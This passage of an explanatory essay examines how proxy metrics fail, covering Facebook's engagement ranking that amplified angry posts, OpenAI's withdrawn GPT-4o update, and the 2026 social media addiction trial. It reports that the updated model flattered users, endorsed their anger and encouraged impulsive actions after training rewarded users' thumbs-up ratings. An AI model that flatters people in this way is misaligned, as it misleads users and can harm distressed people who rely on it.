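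Facebook checked MSI, an engagement metric, against people's stated preferences before launch. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a document described by KEYT. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the answers to adjust its weights for different relationships.

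Signs of divergence came from inside and outside Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email that one of its most successful posts was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. News videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which found the email quoted in Facebook's internal documents, pointed out that BuzzFeed had a vested interest because its business depended on going viral.

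A 2019 report, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found that MSI had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. "Angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. These findings agree with Peretti's complaint, but neither source compares people who had the new ranking with similar people who did not.

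Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri replied, in a news report carried by Canal Meio, that the company had tested several versions of the ranking and done significant research before launch, and that its goal was to improve people's experience. The survey of 69,000 people supports the claim about research but does not show that people's experience improved.

Other critics thought the press had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's article focused on "angry" although Facebook had given all five reactions the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. That is true across the site, but angry reactions can still determine how particular posts rank, as this invented pair shows.

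| Post | Likes | Loves | Angry reactions | Points at 5 per reaction | Points with "angry" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 100 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Political rant | 60 | 2 | 40 | 270 | 70 |

Facebook later reduced the weight of "angry" to zero, according to the Cato Institute. In the example, this puts the wedding photo first. But it would not affect a rant whose readers comment angrily, because a comment earns points whatever its tone. Ben, who replies to posts that infuriate him, would therefore see little difference.

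### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI trains its assistant, ChatGPT, with a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. The update's training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. Instead, the updated model flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

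OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's flattery to a combination of changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI considered thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong, but said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

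Several changes can cause harm together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.6 points ahead, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training then makes flattery more common.

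OpenAI's checks before launch also failed to stop the update. Results from its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, and it examined their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

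*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also describes the launch metric. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI had first explained that it relied too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Measuring over a longer period might not have exposed the problem on its own, because HH also did well on return visits, and experiments have found that people trust flattering assistants more and are more willing to use them again.

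The model that replaced HH had a similar problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored GG, a version from March, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", and the two descriptions can both be true if GG was sycophantic but less so than HH.

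OpenAI also added tests for flattery to its launch process and said it might block a release because of the model's personality, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is a tester's judgement. This gives people some power to stop a launch when they notice a fault that the metrics miss. It works only if managers are willing to block a launch despite favourable metrics, which they were not in April.

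OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for the main model, where a lower score means less flattery.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on prepared conversations | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Frequency in live use, free users | – | 69% lower than GPT-4o |
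| Frequency in live use, paying users | – | 75% lower than GPT-4o |

The live figures come from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests, so the improvement was not confined to prepared questions. But a flattery score is also a proxy, and if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and evaluation, some of the improvement could reflect a shift to flattery that the method does not detect.

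Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying customers after some said they preferred its warmth, and used their feedback to adjust the personality of later models. In OpenAI (2026), a notice of GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because it also counts users without access. If, say, 5% of users had access, 2% of them were using it daily.

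In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Yet in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but it does mean that a rise in use is not by itself evidence of benefit.

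Average ratings can also hide harm to a group even smaller than the susceptible 2% in Williams and Carroll's simulations. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created separate tests for conversations with such signs, which it describes in an addendum to the system card. OpenAI reports that this work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

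### Time-spent goals in the Los Angeles trial

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman named Kaley, whom the court called KGM. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers presented internal documents in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other executives described their efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform. According to the Daily Journal, one of her lawyers also reminded jurors of YouTube's early "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day.

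The documents show that the companies had such goals. A company could meet a target of a billion hours with a billion people watching for an hour each or 200 million watching for five, and the target gives it no reason to prefer the first. Whether the companies knew they were harming children was disputed. Kaley's lawyers said they did, and argued that the designs were deliberately addictive.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that "problematic use", by which he meant spending too much time on Instagram, was real but different from clinical addiction, Good Morning America reports. Whatever the right medical term is, this is an important concession from a company with time-spent goals, because it means some of the time the company was trying to increase was bad for users.

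The companies answered that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems. According to Newsday, YouTube compared itself to television and said Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feed launched in 2020. That figure leaves out ordinary YouTube videos, which she had been watching since long before 2020. A minute a day for more than five years also adds up to over 30 hours, which she could have watched in a month or so of heavy use.

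In March the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding "malice, oppression, or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. By mid-July both companies had appealed, according to KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

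The verdict is narrower than much of the publicity suggested. Kaley's lawyers had to show only that social media was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that it was the main cause. The case also did not concern the effect on an average user. *Is social media addiction real?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that Meta, in a separate lawsuit by several states, argued that the standard psychiatric manuals did not list social media addiction as a diagnosis. The lack of a diagnosis matters for a claim about mental illness, but a feed can waste someone's evenings without making them ill.

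Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory in August 2026, several days into the trial of that lawsuit. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), $5 billion of this depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. A drop in the time teenagers spend on the apps would show that the changes reduced use, but someone would also have to measure sleep, mood or regret to find out whether the changes helped.

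### Why one replacement leads to another

Each replacement addressed a fault that people had already noticed. Watch time discouraged misleading thumbnails but rewarded longer videos. MSI gave people more reason to interact, including by arguing. OpenAI's flattery score made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but some customers then complained that it was cold, and managers worried about usage.

A new proxy can fail partly because the company has to choose it using data from before the change. Facebook's survey asked about comments that people had received when authors had less reason to provoke them. Suppose a friendly comment is worth 1 to the people involved and a hostile one −1. If 10% of 100 comments are hostile, their total value is 80. A ranking that rewards comments might raise the number to 150 and the hostile share to 30%, which would lower the total value to 60. The company would then have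 been wrong to seek more comments, even if the survey was accurate about the earlier ones.

The other reason is commercial. Facebook designed MSI when engagement was falling, and OpenAI set its growth goal after making its assistant less flattering. As long as companies decide what to launch by measuring usage, the same fault can return in another form.

The changes may still have been useful. YouTube was probably better without the misleading thumbnails, and padding may be less of a nuisance than they were. To judge whether a change was an improvement overall, the company would have to compare the old fault and the new one on the same measure of the target outcome.

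### Missing cases and missing comparisons

These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody sued, so they cannot show how often proxies fail. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. It withdrew one, so at least one in five failed, and more did if GG also counts as a failure. For Facebook and YouTube, even the number of changes is unknown. If a company makes 1,000 ranking changes and reporters hear about three bad ones, the other 997 could include anywhere from no failures to hundreds.

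The cases also do not show what would have happened if the companies had kept their old objectives. YouTube's views fell 20% in a day, so the switch almost certainly caused the fall. Political anger on Facebook grew over a longer period, in which elections and news coverage also changed, and nobody outside the company can say how much anger the feed would have contained under the previous ranking. Facebook tested versions of MSI before launch, so it may have unreleased evidence on this.

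All four companies settled with the plaintiffs before the second Los Angeles trial, which was due to open in November 2026 with Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive expected to testify. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. A company with especially damaging documents has more reason to settle, so the exhibits that reach a jury may not be typical of what companies know.
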